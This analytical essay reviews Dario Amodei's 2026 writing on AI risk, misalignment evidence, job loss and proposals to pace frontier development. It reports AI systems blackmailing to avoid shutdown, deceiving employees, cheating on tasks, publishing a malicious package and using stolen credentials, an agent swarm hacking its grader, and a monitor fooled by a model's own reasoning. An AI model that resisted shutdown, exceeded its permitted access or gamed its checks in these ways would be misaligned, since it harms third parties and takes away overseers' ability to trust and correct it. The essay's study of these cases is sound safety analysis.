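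He assumes less in his own argument. Models already behave in strange ways that nobody intended. As they get better at long tasks, some of this behaviour will become coherent and persistent, and some of that will be destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it learned from, or conclude that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. One such failure in a sufficiently capable model could be catastrophic.

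Three experiments support him. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions. In another, they told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employee in charge of the shutdown. Other companies' leading models often did the same. In the third, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. They fixed this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the training tasks.

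Critics say such experiments trap the model. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. The cheating result is good evidence for this because that experiment used Anthropic's real training tasks. The other two experiments show what a model can do in a contrived situation, but not how often it would face one. All three weaken the view he attributes to LeCun, because the unwanted behaviour clearly did arise. None of them shows that it would develop into an attempt to seize power.

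Pessimists complain that Amodei caricatures them when he writes that their theory assumes a model "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Mowshowitz calls this a straw man and quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the theory's originators. Yudkowsky says he described an AI that wanted only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would behave the same way. Mowshowitz adds that even an AI guided by virtues or rules would find power useful. He also quotes Harlan Stewart, who objects that Amodei asks critics to prove that AI will destroy the world, when the companies should have to show that it won't.

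The critics are right about the single goal. Their reply is weaker against Amodei's point that training can shape a model's methods as well as its goals. Mowshowitz expects the humanlike complexity of today's models to disappear as they become more capable, while Amodei hopes that a good character will last. Experiments on today's models can't show which of them is right.

### Ability and motive

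Killing thousands of people takes both motive and ability, and Amodei argues that few people have both. Someone who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a career to lose. The disturbed loner who carries out a school shooting seldom has that training. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs through the post, was one of the exceptions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola, even though one of its leaders had trained in virology.

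Amodei fears that AI will give dangerous abilities to the kinds of people who now lack them. He worries more about patient help over weeks or months, like technical support for someone who keeps getting stuck, than about facts that a model might reveal.

The rarity of people who want to cause mass death protects others only while the skill to do it is also rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in a million has the motive, one in 100,000 has the skill, and the two traits are independent. In a population of 8 billion, 8,000 people would have the motive, and the expected number with both would be 0.08. If AI gave the skill to one person in a hundred, the expected number with both would rise to 80.

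Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that its models had a smaller effect, perhaps doubling or tripling a user's chance of success in several relevant areas. In the example, that would raise 0.08 to at most 0.24. By January 2026 Amodei thought models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree but no training in biology through the whole process.

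The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people would use such help. A biological attack takes months of patience, may infect the attacker and can't easily be aimed at chosen victims. He concedes that he would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people could carry one out. But terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown great patience, and one successful attack could kill millions.

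Amodei relies mainly on classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. In some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest safety assessment, notes that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

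Amodei also wants companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers' orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu.

### Entry-level office jobs

Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within 1 to 5 years, and he repeated the forecast in January 2026. He acknowledges that earlier machines did not cause lasting unemployment. When they took over nearly all farm work, people moved to factories. He expects AI to be different because it will also be good at the new jobs people would otherwise move into. It is also advancing quickly, and developers often fix its weaknesses within months, which leaves people little time to retrain. He also worries that it will replace less able workers first, whatever their profession, so changing careers won't help them.

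Economists could answer that people will keep the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, dealing with a person at all may cost more than that person can add.

In January 2026 Amodei agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He also wrote that government data on how firms adopt AI were not detailed or frequent enough. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use Claude, by industry and task, but it does not measure job losses. The forecast runs until about 2030, so it could still come true. An occupation would have to shrink by 13% a year to lose half its jobs in the five years from January 2026.

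### The technical defences

Besides legislation, Amodei proposes three technical defences against misalignment. The first is to train Claude on a constitution, a document of values that Anthropic uses throughout the later stages of training. The January 2026 version has a few absolute bans, including one on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly it describes a good character and explains the reasons behind it. This approach follows from his theory of personas. If a model can take on a bad character by accident, its developers should give it a good one, described in enough detail to apply in situations the rules don't cover.

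The developer would then use interpretability to check whether the model has that character. It would also monitor the model in use to catch bad behaviour, and publish what it found so that other companies could look for the same fault in their models. Kahn thought such remedies were a better reason to read the essay than its warnings. Amodei said that a feasible goal for 2026 was to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution".

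### Claude's conduct in 2026

The incidents Anthropic studied in September are the best public evidence on that goal. All four took place in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. It needed to buy a phone number to open an email account, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency. Eventually it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Claude used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

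Anthropic first blamed operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that the internet was simulated, but its later experiments undermined that explanation. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three steps since. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

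Whether this breaks Amodei's goal depends on which runs one counts. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs. That rate, one run in 23,500, fits "almost never". But in most of the 141,000 runs, Claude faced no comparable temptation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. A constitution matters most in situations that nobody planned for, and by that standard Claude was still far from the goal in September.

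The improvement in the newer models is also hard to interpret because, before taking harmful actions, they always stated correctly that the exercise was a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they can tell that someone is testing them. Amodei had raised this problem in January, when he wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of its safety tests, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity so that it no longer treated the situation as a test.

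Both sides of the argument about misalignment can cite the Mythos 5 incident as evidence. The model sought money and credentials because they were useful for its task, which resembles the pessimists' account of power-seeking more than Amodei's examples of a model acting out science fiction. But Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done, which supports people who think the fear of rebellion is exaggerated.

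Anthropic found that its newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, would have reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Three METR researchers reviewed that judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They guessed that "low" was right, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples that the company had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published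 evidence did. Their review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless the defences improve as well.

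## The policy essays of 2026: from disclosure rules to slowing AI development

In January 2026 Amodei warned of dangers that could kill millions of people, but the laws he asked for mostly required AI companies to publish information about their safety work. By the end of November he wanted governments to be able to stop a company from training a model.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned against "doomerism" and asked for narrow rules at first, mainly on disclosure. Stronger ones could follow if evidence of danger built up. In June he explained that nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take in 2023 and 2024, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the main dangers. Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary safety rules, and he wrote that requirements that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. The same worry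 gave him mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks. Disclosure would supply the evidence for better laws later, and Anthropic backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Disclosing first, then learning, then legislating is a sensible order for a slow-moving technology. But in Amodei's thought experiment, fifty million geniuses arrive in about 2027, which left roughly a year for all three steps.

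### Testing models like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the time for disclosure alone had passed. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. Congress can take several years to act, and he feared that AI could go from a toy to a country of geniuses in that time. The essay covers five areas of policy:

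- Public safety, where he wants mandatory testing of the most advanced models.
- Jobs and taxes, where he wants to slow job losses and support the people who lose work.
- Science, where he worries that drug regulators and similar agencies won't cope with a flood of AI-assisted inventions.
- Civil liberties, where he would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and stop the government from buying personal data for mass surveillance. He would also give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.
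- Geopolitics, where he wants democracies to share chips with one another and withhold them from adversaries.

Amodei bases his testing proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would assess any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model presented an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release. The law would limit this power to the four risks and include safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft, stage mock attacks on their own systems, and report serious incidents promptly.

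Amodei didn't want to write stricter rules yet, but he thought they might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

On jobs, he argues that powerful AI could upset the usual trade-off between growth and equality. Governments normally hesitate to tax and redistribute because growth is fragile. If AI made growth fast and robust but wiped out many jobs, sharing the proceeds would become the harder problem. He proposes three kinds of response:

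- Governments should collect better statistics on jobs lost to AI, using data that companies like Anthropic don't have.
- They should slow the losses with tax incentives for employers who keep staff, grants for retraining, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job.
- If demand for labour falls permanently, they should support a large part of the workforce through a universal basic income or publicly funded investment accounts. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for the basic income.

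Amodei accepts that some of these measures would make the economy less efficient, because he expects AI's productivity gains to cover the cost. He gives no tax rate, payment level or trigger for moving from incentives to permanent support, so readers cannot tell whether the gains would be enough. Wage insurance helps only people who find another job, and he forecasts that AI may eventually be better at the new jobs too.

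### Two reasons to slow down

The proposals in the June essay would have regulated the release of AI models without slowing their development. Anthropic had already raised the possibility of a slowdown in *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. The company suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

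On 12 September Amodei himself called for slowing AI development, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A few days earlier an Anthropic employee had resigned, accusing the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He wrote that this was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

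METR tested something close to this claim with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. This supports Amodei's claims about both the acceleration and its cause, at least for tasks with clear goals. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up.

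Anthropic described the acceleration more cautiously in a securities filing on 10 November. It said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

METR's estimate also suggests that a slowdown could be modest. If the estimate is right, Anthropic could halve its pace on well-specified tasks and still improve its models as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

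Full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, has not happened yet. A commenter replying to Mowshowitz suggested that the AIs might stop it themselves, since a system smarter than people would see the danger of building something even smarter. Even if they did, the commenter expected AI to overtake humans in every other strategically relevant ability, so this would be little comfort.

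Amodei's other reason was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

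The June proposal would not have stopped the agents, because it let the government block only a model's release and the agents were taking a test at the time.

### Why now, and how

Amodei still thinks the pause others had asked for in 2023 made little sense then, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Using them to study how advanced AI might go wrong would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, so researchers could make good use of extra time.

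This is a good answer about laboratory research but a weaker one about politics. Amodei said in June that legislation takes years, and a pause in 2023 would have given legislators some of that time. He could reply that they would not have known what laws to write.

His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
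2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democracies seek similar limits with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

The evaluators matter most, because without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it had slowed down. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

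### Quick agreement and its critics

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Two days later, *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts, President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy".

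The companies were slower to agree on the details. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had gone over three pacing proposals with his staff. The article predicted that the companies would struggle to agree on one.

Karpf (2026) makes the most detailed criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei had compared his evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. If they were paid as much, they would depend on people invested in the company. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before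 its collapse.

METR's work in the autumn offers evidence for both sides. Its reviewers publicly called part of Anthropic's August risk report far from adequate, and METR said the report had understated the acceleration, which is evidence that it was not a captured auditor. But Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could see. An evaluator with legal authority would be in a stronger position to dispute such decisions.

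Karpf also thinks Amodei's conscience and interests conflict. He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed its shares in November. Other writers see a commercial advantage in the slowdown itself. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may be a poor sales pitch. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) also believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that rapid AI improvement has created several business problems for the labs, which a slower pace would ease.

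A rule that slowed every company equally would protect whichever company was ahead, which in September was Anthropic. The rules Amodei proposed in November would favor Anthropic less, because some of them apply only to models that advance the frontier and so restrict the leading company most.

### A leaked bill and five principles

Between the two pacing essays, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The leaked bill was also weaker than what Amodei had asked for in June and what he would ask for six weeks later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

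| | June essay | Draft bill, October | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private testers that it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who need no licence | Government agencies or licensed private testers |
| When the government can block a model | If it presents an unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | If it presents an unacceptable risk to the public |
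| State laws | No position | Overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |

Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Karpf had warned in September that Amodei's proposals could change whenever they hindered Anthropic, and the draft is the best evidence for his suspicion. The revised bill will be a better guide to the company's position than either essay.

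The November essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

1. Companies assess a frontier model's risks each time they begin training one or start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models, and the government can block training and internal use as well as release.
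3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry, by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The power over training and internal use closes the gap that the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident exposed.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can add to it (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He would also leave existing liability law intact, so a company that failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the harm it caused, even if it had complied with every AI regulation. But he doesn't think lawsuits are enough on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier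 Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

The essay also answers the charge that Amodei trusts the industry to police itself. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Here Amodei concedes much of Karpf's case. The third principle would give the evaluators the legal backing that Karpf says they need, but it leaves open who pays them.

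The president could also veto any such law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### How much the delays would delay

The speed limit is the newest idea of the five. Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. A complete ban on AI-assisted research would be impractical because AI already does plenty of routine work for its developers.

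Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which still lets a new model work on safety and security. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection from theft. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

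In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effects of the delays. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

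These numbers are medians from very wide ranges, but it makes sense that they are small. During a waiting period, the company keeps using its previous model, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given. During the training delay, its other research continues. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement. A company could weaken the rule by releasing a series of models, each only slightly better than the last.

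A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a training run and been busy refining the result anyway. Another commenter counted the transfer of so many researchers to safety work among several costly steps Anthropic was taking. Embedded evaluators should be able to tell whether the delay was real, because they could see whether Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November.

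Lifland supports most of the five principles but wants much more. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would also rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than tie permission to safety gains, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe enough.

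### The race to the top

Amodei justifies building the technology he fears with a theory he calls the race to the top. He argues that if a careful company succeeds, its competitors will copy its safety practices. In the November essay, he says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The theory works best when the careful company is in the lead, but leading also speeds up the whole field, and he admits that Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly.

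The embedded evaluators are Amodei's best example so far. Within hours, Altman promised to match them, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. A promise is easy to make, though, and Altman gave no starting date.

Other lab leaders generally write less than Amodei and commit themselves to less. Weinberg, in *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, notes that Amodei habitually sends high-stakes messages through essays on his own site, which run from 3,800 words in September to 20,000 in January. Altman's blog post *The Intelligence Age* (2024) is little more than 1,000 words long and says that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", or about 5 to 14 years if "a few" means two to five. He was more precise in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he predicted that AI would probably produce novel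 insights in 2026, and AI's mathematical proofs have since shown him to be right. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-wide body to test frontier models, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). Such a body would bind the industry if it were created, but the proposal is not a promise about what Hassabis's own company will do, whereas Amodei's commitments include numbers that an evaluator can check.

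Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but thinks the theory sets too low a standard. He calls Anthropic's version of the top "still woefully inadequate" and writes that the company, by racing to build superintelligence, pushes its rivals to race as well. He also says Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small. The waiting period illustrates the low standard, since if every competitor copied Anthropic, each would wait 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to require.
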